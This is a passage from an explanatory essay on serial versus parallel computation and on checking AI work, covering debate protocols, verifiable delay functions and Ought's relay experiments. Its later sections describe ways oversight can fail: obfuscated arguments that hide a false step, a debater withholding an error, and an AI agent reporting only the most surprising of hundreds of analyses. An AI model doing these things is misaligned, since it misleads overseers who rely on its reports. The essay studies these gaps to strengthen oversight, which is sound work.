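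Some waiting remains because a worker can't finish a merge until the lists being merged are complete, although Cole's method lets the work start earlier. Handing over results can also take longer than comparing items. If each round took 15 minutes because workers had to wait for messages, Batcher's network would need more than two days to sort a million items. Giving each worker more to do reduces the number of handovers but gives a supervisor a larger piece of work to check.

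These delays make sorting slower, but workers with short, isolated tasks can still do it. Segerie also thought that splitting tasks would remain useful for verifying the output of human-level systems, even if it could not handle every task. Checking that a list is sorted involves even less waiting than sorting it, because workers can compare all neighbouring items at the same time.

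## Which tasks have a long chain of steps that cannot be shortened?

A single worker needs about 20 million steps to sort a million items, but enough workers can do it in a few hundred rounds or fewer. Nobody has found a comparable speedup for some other tasks, but a fast parallel method for them could still exist. To prove that a task is serial, computer scientists would have to rule out every such method, and they can't yet do this for any task that one worker can finish in a reasonable time. They can show that certain tasks are at least as hard to parallelise as every other task in a very large class.

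### P and NC

That large class is P, the yes-or-no problems that one worker can solve in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem belongs to NC ("Nick's class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger) if many workers can solve it together, where the number of rounds is at most a fixed power of log n and the number of workers is at most a fixed power of n. Sorting easily meets this standard. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one worker could do everyone's steps in turn.

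NC is only a rough guide to what is practical. A method that takes (log₂ n)³ rounds puts a task in NC, but it would need about 8,000 rounds for an input of a million items. A method that takes √n rounds would need only 1,000, but √n grows too fast for the method to put a task in NC. NC also allows n³ workers, which is a billion billion for a million items.

A problem can turn out to be in NC after years of failed attempts to put it there. Suppose there are n applicants and n jobs, each applicant can do only some of the jobs, and we want to know whether everyone can have a job at once. A standard method fills one job at a time, moving earlier applicants around to make room, which looks like a long chain of steps. Fast parallel methods that rely on random choices have existed since the 1980s. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) explains a new method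 that needs no randomness and so puts the problem in NC.

### If one such problem parallelised well, all of P would

The standard example of a problem that seems to be outside NC is the circuit value problem. The task is to find the output of the last gate in a network of logic gates, given the wiring and the input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The obvious method is to evaluate each gate once the gates that feed it are done. If the longest path has 10,000 gates, this method takes 10,000 rounds, however many workers there are.

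Any computation in P can be written as such a network. A computer's memory at one moment is a row of bits, and fixed rules determine the next row from the current one. A few layers of gates can compute each new row, so a computation of 1,000 steps becomes a network with a few thousand layers. The layers repeat the same pattern, so many workers can write out different parts of the network at the same time.

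A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore work for every problem in P. Workers could quickly draw up the network for the problem and quickly evaluate it, so P would equal NC. A problem in P with this property is called P-complete. Maximum flow, which asks whether a network of pipes with given capacities can carry more than a certain amount from one point to another, is also P-complete. Matching applicants to jobs is a special case of maximum flow in which every pipe has a capacity of one, so a small change in a task can greatly affect how much parallel work speeds it up.

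### Why a long chain is not enough

A network can contain a long path and still be quick to evaluate in parallel. Suppose 1,000 gates stand in a row, and each combines the previous gate's output bit with a new input. While one team evaluates the first 500 gates, a second team can start at gate 501 and compute the final result for both possible outputs of gate 500. When the first team finishes, its output determines which result is correct. Both teams can divide their halves in the same way, so the whole row takes about ten rounds of combining results.

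This works because only one bit crosses the middle. The same idea extends to any network in which each gate's output goes to just one other gate. But in a general circuit, later gates reuse many earlier results, so many bits can cross the middle. If 100 bits cross, the second team has to prepare for 2¹⁰⁰ cases, more than 10³⁰.

The same applies to a tree of human workers. Someone who asks a yes-or-no subquestion can prepare for both answers while waiting, but a paragraph-long answer has too many possibilities to prepare for. Serial work is hard to avoid when each stage depends on a lot of information from the previous stage that nobody can predict or summarise in advance.

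### What is still unproved in December 2026

P-complete problems are inherently serial only if P and NC differ. Most researchers believe they do, but the question was still open in early December 2026. It is separate from the better-known P versus NP question, also open, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there are no good approaches to P versus NP.

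Researchers have proved much weaker results about P and NC than the ones they believe to be true. In the 1990s, Ketan Mulmuley proved that maximum flow has no fast parallel method on machines that can do arithmetic with whole numbers but can't work with their individual bits. Ordinary computers can work with bits, so the proof does not apply to them.

For general circuits, researchers have long struggled to prove that natural problems need more gates than a fixed multiple of the input's size. An OpenAI model may have proved such a bound in November 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed an argument in an OpenAI preprint that checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. Independent specialists still have to verify the argument.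 A proof separating P from NC would have to show that some problem in P has no suitable circuit of small depth, even with n¹⁰⁰ gates.

The same month, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proof. Neither result shows whether P and NC differ.

Widely used assumptions about hardness can be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (1999) held that every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for a formula with n variables, where c is some positive constant. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations. The exponent in the step count of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as n log log n/√(log n), which is slower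 than n. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not directly affect whether P equals NC, since the new algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results relying on the hypothesis may still be true. But much of the evidence for P ≠ NC is that nobody has found a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem despite decades of work, and the hypothesis had similar support.

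### Squaring a number 80 trillion times

Repeated squaring is the cleanest example of a task that seems to be serial. Start with 2, square it, divide by a fixed number n and keep only the remainder. Then square the remainder, divide by n again, and so on. With n = 253, the first ten squarings give:

```
squarings    0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9   10
remainder    2    4   16    3    9   81  236   36   31  202   71
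```

Each squaring needs the remainder from the one before. After t squarings, the result is the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n. Taking the remainder at each step keeps every result smaller than n. Otherwise, the tenth squaring would produce a 309-digit number.

Anyone who knows the prime factors of n can skip most of the chain. Here n = 11 × 23, and the remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 powers. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, so 2¹⁴⁴ gives the same answer, 71. Even after a million squarings, the reduced exponent would be below 220. But nobody knows a practical way to find the factors with today's computers if n is the product of two large, well-chosen primes.

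Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this in 1996 to design time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret for a certain length of time. The creator knows the factors of n and can quickly compute the result of the squarings, which unlocks the message. Everyone else has to do the squarings. A puzzle based on guessing a secret key would not work as well, because a thousand computers could each try a thousandth of the keys.

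In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle of this kind for MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It used a 616-digit n and required about 79.7 trillion squarings, which Rivest expected to take 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019 after about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary desktop processor. A group called Cryptophage was close to finishing the same computation in about two months with specialised hardware.

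Neither had found a way to shorten the chain. Fabrot's computer did about 720,000 squarings per second, while solving the whole puzzle in two months requires about 15 million per second. Hardware can work on many digits of a number at once, so extra circuitry can make each squaring faster. Rivest had the number of steps right but misjudged how long each would take.

If workers start with an unknown number x and can only add and multiply, they cannot shorten the chain. Each multiplication can at most double the highest power of x, so reaching x^(2^t) takes at least t rounds. This argument does not cover shortcuts that use remainders, such as the one that uses the factors of n. Nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete, and the main evidence that it is serial is that cryptographers have found no shortcut without the factors in three decades. A large enough quantum computer could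 find the factors and skip the chain. Even without one, checking somebody else's squarings involves much less waiting than doing them.

### How much a serial part costs

Most large jobs are partly serial. Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, of which 10 hours are a chain of steps that only one person can work on at a time. Everyone else waits during those 10 hours, and the other 90 are split evenly among the workers. Ten workers would need 10 + 90/10 = 19 hours and 100 workers would need 10.9, but no number of workers could finish in less than 10.

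Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, expresses this as a formula. If a fraction s of the work is serial, p workers are faster than one by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

With s = 0.1, the factor is about 5.3 for ten workers and 9.2 for 100, and it never reaches 10.

The formula assumes that nobody else can work during the serial part, unlike the limits based on total work and serial depth. With 100 hours of work and a depth of 10 hours, ten workers need at least 10 hours and at most 100/10 + 10 = 20 hours. They can reach the lower limit if one worker follows the chain while the other nine each do 10 hours of the remaining work. The order in which people start the pieces can therefore matter almost as much as the number of people.

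In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people often use extra computers to take on larger jobs. If the serial part of a job stays at 10 hours while the rest grows to 990, 99 workers can finish in 20 hours what would take one worker 1,000. Taking on a larger job doesn't help when the chain of steps grows with it, as it does in a puzzle with more squarings.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

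*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI. It hypothesizes that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. The paper calls a problem parallel if it can be solved by circuits of polynomial size whose depth is at most a power of log n, where n is the size of the input. It calls all other problems inherently serial. The parallel problems form the class NC, even though the circuits may include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

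By this definition, problems outside P also count as serial. Liu and colleagues concentrate on P because, for harder problems, the amount of work is usually a bigger obstacle than the order in which it must be done. They hypothesise that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical question answering.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. A 0 takes the value of the cell to its right, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1.

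```
row 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 1
row 1    0 0 0 0 0 1 1
row 2    0 0 0 0 1 1 1
row 3    0 0 0 1 1 0 1
row 4    0 0 1 1 1 1 1
row 5    0 1 1 0 0 0 1
row 6    1 1 1 0 0 1 1
```

Predicting a cell in Rule 110 after N rows is P-complete, because Rule 110 can efficiently simulate any computer. The direct method needs up to N² cell updates but only N rounds, since workers can update all the cells in a row at the same time. For 1,000 rows, that is up to a million updates in 1,000 rounds.

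The similar-looking Rule 90 has a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,024 rows, each cell depends only on the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right. This shortcut is not apparent from the rule's row-by-row definition.

Many-body mechanics means predicting how objects move as they push, pull and collide. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that idealised billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can act as logic gates. A general method for predicting the balls' motion could therefore evaluate circuits. But the balls must be carefully arranged to act as gates, and many real systems are simpler. If none of the balls collide, for example, each moves in a straight line, and workers can predict each one separately.

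Liu and colleagues add that a good record of the current state makes the next step easy to predict. If a ball rolls behind a wall in a video, a model that has tracked its position and speed can work out where it will be next. Without that record, the model has to replay every collision since the ball was last in view. Similarly, a worker who takes over a half-finished task with poor notes has to reconstruct the earlier steps.

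Liu and colleagues construct sequential decision problems and prove that even choosing approximately the best actions in them is inherently serial, assuming that P and NC differ. They designed these problems for the proof, so the result doesn't show how common serial decisions are in practice. The paper also cites an experiment on teaching a simulated humanoid to move, in which a neural network with eight layers of 256 units did better than a four-layer network 16 times as wide. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible, such as deeper networks being easier to train on that task.

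The argument about mathematics is less direct. The quantities in a school word problem depend on one another, much as gates do in a circuit, and evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations is P-complete. This suggests that problems of unlimited length could be serial, but the grade-school problems in the benchmark that Liu and colleagues discuss usually take two to eight steps.

Liu and colleagues also cite experiments on harder mathematics in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter chains with the same total length. But every voter attempted the whole problem, so the experiments do not test what would happen if workers each took a different part.

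P-completeness concerns a problem's worst case, so a P-complete problem can still have parallel solutions for most of the cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also need much less serial work than an exact one. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, developers can limit how many steps ahead it looks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for experiments that measure how serial real tasks are.

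### What a language model can do in one pass

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. Each layer handles all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the input at once, but needs the output of the layer before it. A model with 96 layers therefore does 96 stages of work in one pass, whether the input has 100 tokens or 100,000. Making the layers wider lets the model do more at each stage, but does not add stages.

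Researchers have shown that one pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve with a constant number of layers. Such circuits can sort a list, but there are probably many simple tasks they can't do.

One example is finding the final order of five labelled cups after 1,000 instructions for rearranging them. Workers can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. The task is therefore in NC. But the number of rounds grows with the list, and most researchers believe that no fixed number of transformer layers would be enough for every length. A transformer may handle short lists in one pass and fail on longer ones.

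One pass of a fixed transformer can't solve general cases of inherently serial problems, if any such problems exist. Liu and colleagues state this more broadly, describing transformers as provably unable to solve them. Whether the four examples are inherently serial depends on whether P differs from NC, which has not been proved.

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, removes the limit. A transformer produces one token per pass, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. In the cup example, a model can write down the arrangement after each instruction, then use it to work out the next. A model with 96 layers goes through 3,145,728 layer steps in sequence when it writes 32,768 tokens one by one, compared with 96 when it reads the same text all at once.

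With a polynomial number of written steps, a fixed-depth transformer can in principle solve any problem in P. This result shows that suitable model weights exist, but it does not guarantee that training will find them. The model also has to write useful steps, because filler tokens would add passes without carrying the arrangement of the cups from one pass to the next. Chain of thought makes serial tasks possible, but it does not make them parallel, because the passes still happen one after another.

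Repeated computation doesn't always add useful depth. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, start with random noise and turn it into an answer over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network is in TC⁰ and the output has a fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model can't solve problems outside TC⁰, even with unlimited rounds.

The depth limit also rules out perfect single-pass distillation for some tasks. If a tree's work includes a long chain of steps that cannot be shortened, a fixed-depth model can't reproduce all the tree's answers in one pass once the inputs are long enough. It would have to write out intermediate steps or use a shortcut that is sometimes wrong.

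### Waiting for results from the world

In all of these examples, the information needed to find the answer is available at the start, and the delay comes from computing with it. Experiments and debugging can also be serial because choosing the next step requires seeing the result of the last one. A chemist, for example, may need to know whether one reaction worked before deciding what to try next. If a project needs 20 such experiments in a row and each takes a week, it takes 20 weeks even if the thinking in between is instantaneous.

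Running more tests at once can sometimes reduce the number of rounds. Suppose one of 1,024 changes broke a program. A programmer can test the version halfway through, see which half contains the bad change, and repeat with that half, which takes ten tests in a row. With 31 computers, the programmer can test 31 evenly spaced versions at once and narrow the search to 32 changes. Another 31 tests, also run at once, find the bad change. This takes 62 tests instead of ten, but only two rounds.

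That works because the programmer already has every version of the program and can copy it freely. If a program crashes as soon as it starts, faults in later parts of the code may stay hidden until somebody repairs the first one, however many computers are available for testing. Copying can also be impossible. A city can't build 31 transit systems side by side to see which works best, so it can't use copies to avoid a delay like the ten-year wait to judge a transit plan in Christiano's example.

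A simulation can replace some of the waiting with computation. Planners with a good model of a city's traffic could test 1,000 transit plans at the same time without building any of them. But within each simulation, traffic in one year affects where people live and work the next, so the computation may itself be a long chain of steps. If the model leaves out something important, such as how people respond to higher fares, the planners may not find out until the system is running.

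## Can serial work be checked in parallel?

In oversight, an AI system has often already produced a result, and its supervisors need to check whether it is right. Checking the result can take far less elapsed time than producing it, even when the steps of the task had to be done one after another.

Workers can check that n items are in order by making all n − 1 comparisons of neighbours at once. They also have to check that no items were lost or added, because someone asked to sort 6, 3, 8 and 1 could return 1, 1, 1 and 1, which would pass every comparison.

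Labels make this second check just as easy to divide. Whoever sorts the list labels each item in both the old and new lists with its position in the other list. For each item in the new list, a worker goes to the labeled position in the old list and confirms that the same item is there and that its label points back to where the worker started. If every item passes, no two new items match the same old item, so if the lists are equally long, they contain the same items. For a list of about a million items, the two checks take about 2.1 million small tasks, compared with 20 million comparisons for merge sort.

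### Eight squarings, eight checkers

Sorting parallelises well anyway. Repeated squaring is a harder test, because it seems to be serial. Starting with 2 and keeping only the remainder after division by 209, eight squarings give:

```
squarings    0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
remainder    2    4   16   47  119  158   93   80  130
```

Somebody has to compute these from left to right. Once they are on paper, eight workers can each check one step at the same time. One confirms that 16² = 256 leaves a remainder of 47, and another confirms that 93² = 8,649 leaves 80.

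Now suppose that whoever did the squarings made a slip at the fourth, wrote 120 instead of 119, and carried on correctly from there:

```
squarings    0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
remainder    2    4   16   47  120  188   23  111  199
```

The last five remainders are all wrong, but only the fourth link is faulty. The worker who squares 47 finds the error. The other seven find none, since 188 does follow from 120. If nobody checks the fourth link, the wrong answer goes undetected.

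The same method works for any computation that leaves a transcript, a written record of every intermediate state. The answer is right if the first state is right and each state follows from the one before. If the computation has T steps, T workers can check them all in one round. If verdicts can be combined only two at a time, combining them takes about log₂ T more rounds. For a circuit, the transcript lists the output of every gate, and each worker checks one gate's output against its inputs. So even P-complete problems, which researchers believe are inherently serial, have transcripts that many workers can check quickly.

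Rivest's time-lock puzzle, for example, took Bernard Fabrot's computer about three and a half years. A record of every remainder would fill about 20 million gigabytes, but a record of every millionth one would fill only about 20 gigabytes. With the shorter record, 1,000 computers as fast as Fabrot's could redo the stretches between recorded remainders and check the whole chain in about 31 hours.

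The checkers would still do all 79.7 trillion squarings between them. Checking a full transcript in parallel saves time but takes about as much total work as the original computation, which matters when the checkers are people. Checking a million steps at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, however many people share it.

### Halving a disagreement

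Two parties who disagree can spare the supervisors nearly all of this work. Suppose Alice claims that eight squarings turn 2 into 199, as in the faulty chain, and Bob says that they don't. Alice has to state the remainder after four squarings, and she says 120. She is now claiming that four squarings turn 2 into 120 and that four more turn 120 into 199. If her original claim is false, at least one of these two claims is false, whatever remainder she states. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice has to state the remainder halfway through it.

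```
disputed claim                  Alice's midpoint   Bob disputes
8 squarings turn 2 into 199     120                first half
4 squarings turn 2 into 120     16                 second half
2 squarings turn 16 into 120    47                 second half
1 squaring turns 47 into 120    none left          a judge checks
```

The judge squares 47, gets 2,209, and finds a remainder of 119, so Alice loses. The judge has done one of the eight squarings. If Alice had been telling the truth, all her midpoints would have been right, and any path Bob chose would have ended at a correct step.

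Narrowing a dispute over T steps to a single step takes about log₂ T rounds, which is 20 for a million steps and 47 for Rivest's puzzle. This is binary search, which programmers also use to find which change broke a program. The judge has little to check because Bob chooses which half of each claim to dispute. Without his choices, the judge would have to follow both halves of every claim and end up checking all T steps.

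However, Bob has to know which half is wrong. If Alice gives only midpoints, he must redo the squarings one after another. If she publishes the whole transcript, he can have many workers check its steps in parallel and then point the judge directly to the wrong one.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on disagreements of this kind. In a zero-sum game, two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

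In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and they never list every reason for or against each place.

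Serial arguments fit the debate format because they can be split in half. Irving and colleagues observe that an argument which seems irreducibly long can become a shallow tree if a debater states the conclusion of its first half and the debaters then choose which half to discuss.

They also worked out which problems debate could solve in theory if the judge were a simple polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, the judge can solve only problems in P. If an AI system offers evidence for its answer and the judge only has to check it, they can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Letting a second system reply extends the range further, and so does each additional round. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE.

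PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes both P and NP. A computation with 100 bits of memory can run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than 10³⁰, before it has to repeat a state. Halving would settle a dispute about such a computation in 100 rounds. So in this idealised setting, the length of a computation alone doesn't prevent a weak judge from checking it.

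But the debaters would need to know the state after 2⁹⁹ steps, and no computer could get that far. The theorem assumes that they have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. They expect debate to be useful only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question for each setting. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A classifier that could see only six pixels per image was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two competing systems chose the pixels. This is encouraging for competition between systems, but recognising a digit doesn't involve a long argument that could be split into parts.

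Debate is closely related to amplification, but amplification relies on a person to think of good subquestions, while in debate an AI system looks for the weak point. Picking the best of 1,000 holiday destinations would take a tree of workers ten levels deep if each worker compared two. In a debate, Alice names one destination, and Bob wins by naming a better one.

### How little the judge has to read

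*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate about the output of a circuit. One method starts at the final gate. One debater defends the claim that an AND gate outputs 0 by pointing to an input that is 0, and the other defends the claim that an OR gate outputs 1 by pointing to an input that is 1. They work down to one of the circuit's original inputs, which the judge looks up. The judge reads at most one bit per layer, plus one, so this method is slow for circuits with great serial depth.

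In a second method, the amount the judge reads doesn't depend on the task's serial depth. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, whose length in bits is log₂ of the number of gates, rounded up, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge may have to read 1,001 bits with the first method but only 23 with the second.

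The judge can't do much better, because if the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. It is an open question whether the judge can still read so few bits when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computation hides a practical problem. A lie might take little effort to construct but an enormous amount to expose, in which case the honest side would lose in practice. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge needs much less. "Doubly efficient" refers to the savings for the honest side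 and the judge.

Their model treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The task is a computation of T steps, some of which consult the oracle. Reviewing a contract could be such a computation, with a human judgement on every passage. In the table, S is the memory the computation uses and l is the length of a question to the oracle. The table omits constant factors.

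| Protocol | Each honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice states midpoints and Bob picks halves | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Alice writes the full transcript and Bob names one step | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
| Full transcript, when human answers vary | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the first two protocols, the debaters do all the long serial work, and the judge checks a single step. The number of human judgements stays the same whether the contract has 100 passages or 100,000. The logarithm in the debaters' work comes from tracking where the computation reads and writes in memory.

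During training, the debaters predict what a person would say about each passage, and developers consult a real person only when the judge needs an answer. After training, no person takes part. Users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The third protocol deals with disagreement among people. Halving fails for computations that involve chance, as Irving and colleagues had already noticed. If a simulation flips a coin at every step, Alice can claim it came up heads 100 times in a row. The whole sequence is almost impossible, but each flip is plausible, so Bob has no single step to dispute.

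Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the choice of outcomes away from Alice. At each step, Alice states only a probability. Alice and Bob then each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add the two, and drop any whole part. The outcome is "yes" if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't steer the outcome.

In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude studies with clear flaws. She claims that a person would find such a flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

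Small errors can still add up over many steps, and K measures how much. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end may be off by up to K points. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T. The protocol saves human effort on long computations only if K is much smaller than √T, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

Even a fixed number of judgements can be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million sampled judgements of the disputed step, about 20 times the number of steps in a million-step computation. A more careful analysis might reduce this number a great deal, but the theorem shows only how the number of judgements grows, not that it is small enough to be practical.

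The guarantee also requires a transcript that people could have checked in full, given enough time. For software, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a system that writes code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Giving that detail only for the disputed part would take much less work, but it allows obfuscated arguments, in which a false claim rests on so many plausible parts that nobody can find the faulty one.

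### Proofs that need no opponent

For repeated squaring, a single untrusted party can convince a checker, with no opponent and without either of them knowing the factors of the modulus. Pietrzak (2018), in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*, starts with the same halving step. The prover claims that T squarings turn x into y, and states the midpoint μ. Both resulting claims are about T/2 squarings, and the checker merges them into one. The checker picks a random number r, and both sides compute

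x′ = xʳ · μ and y′ = μʳ · y

keeping only remainders. If T/2 squarings turn x into μ and μ into y, they also turn x′ into y′, because squaring a product gives the product of the squares.

In the chain above, x = 2, μ = 119 and y = 130. With r = 3, x′ is 116 and y′ is 5. Four squarings of 116 give 80, 130, 180 and 5, which matches y′. For the false claim, with μ = 120 and y = 199, the same r gives x′ = 124 and y′ = 120. Four squarings of 124 end at 80, not 120, so the merged claim is also false. With a suitable large modulus and a wide enough choice of r, a false claim almost never becomes true by luck, because the prover has to state μ before learning r.

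Each merge leaves one claim that is half as long, so about log₂ T rounds are enough. For a 2,048-bit modulus and up to about a trillion squarings, Pietrzak gives the proof size as about 10 kilobytes. Checking the proof takes about as much computation as three RSA exponentiations. An RSA exponentiation is a standard operation in cryptography that takes a few thousand multiplications.

Benjamin Wesolowski found a different method at about the same time. The checker picks a random prime ℓ, and the prover divides 2ᵀ by ℓ to get a quotient q and a remainder s. The prover sends π, the remainder of x^q, and the checker confirms that π^ℓ · xˢ gives y. For eight squarings of 2 and ℓ = 7, dividing 2⁸ = 256 by 7 gives q = 36 and s = 4, and π, the remainder of 2³⁶, is 20. The checker calculates that 20⁷ leaves a remainder of 191, and that 191 × 2⁴ leaves 130, the correct y.

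Boneh, Bünz and Fisch's *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* compares Wesolowski's proof, which is a single number, with Pietrzak's, which contains about log₂ T numbers. Pietrzak's proof takes less computation to produce. After a billion squarings, a prover who has stored some of the intermediate remainders needs about 65,000 more operations to produce it. Both methods are practical. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a project that looks for very large primes, uses proofs of this type to confirm its tests, and *PoVD* (2026) builds on Wesolowski's method to help computers in a network agree on a shared record.

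These methods depend on the algebra of squaring, and two human judgements can't be merged by multiplying them. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for proofs by a single AI system that would work when a computation consults an oracle. No such method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every answer from the oracle being right, the checker may have to repeat every question.

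Spot checks can work if a few wrong answers don't change the result. Suppose up to 1 per cent of the answers can be wrong without changing it. If more are wrong, 500 random checks will find at least one error more than 99 per cent of the time, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten million. Some checking may still have to be done in sequence when later questions depend on earlier answers. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the number of checks grows with the number of such stages. Another avoids this but is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

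### When the steps are right and the whole may not be

All of these methods need a record that somebody can check. The record can set out any valid reasoning that leads to the answer, even if the AI system reached it another way. But there may be no such reasoning short enough to write down in steps that people can follow. For example, an AI system might recognise a promising drug from patterns in millions of experiments and be able to give a judge only its recommendation.

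Someone also has to contest the record or check it thoroughly. If one link in a million is faulty, 1,000 random checks have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Debate relies on an opponent to find the error, so it fails if the opponent misses it or withholds it. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of which is truthful.

The judge must also be able to recognise a correct step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who knows none of these words can still see that the conclusion follows. It is less clear whether people would do this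 reliably through a long debate, or accept a correct step that contradicts their existing beliefs.

Combining the steps can be as hard as checking them. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 papers meet this standard and the claim is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single error reverses the verdict, and Bob may have to check all 50. Under the paper's proposed rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her case is this fragile. She can therefore lose even when her claim is true, if she has no less fragile argument for it.

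Debaters who count papers have a rule for combining the evidence, but there may be no such rule for judging whether a contract is fair. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but they aren't sure it works in general. Two clauses of a contract can each be reasonable and still conflict. A debater can point out one such pair among the 499,500 in a contract of 1,000 clauses. Pointing to a problem is harder when dozens of clauses each slightly favour one side and none is unreasonable alone.

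A transcript can also mislead by omission. An AI agent that analyses survey data could compute results for hundreds of subgroups and report only the most surprising one. Every calculation in the report would pass inspection, and a checker could detect the selective reporting only if the transcript included the discarded analyses.

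## Can people solve hard problems in short, isolated pieces?

Checking a finished record in pieces is easier than producing it in pieces, because someone has already decided what the pieces are. Ought tested both with groups of people from 2018 to 2020.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a code editor, then handed both to somebody new to the problem. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

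In the relay, 103 volunteers began 40 problems and solved four of them in 48 hours of work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Only 25 of the problems reached more than five people. An early count by Ought (2018) was slightly lower, with 98 players taking 281 turns over 47 hours.

Forty-eight hours spread over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, or about seven ten-minute turns. The average problem therefore got no more time than one programmer might have needed. The result suggests that handing over work every ten minutes hurts performance, but a longer chain of programmers might have solved many of the remaining problems.

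The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made a lot of progress, but one line of their program failed to mark a number's first digit as used, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. It would have taken seconds to fix, but ten minutes was not enough time for a player to understand both the puzzle and the program well enough to find it.

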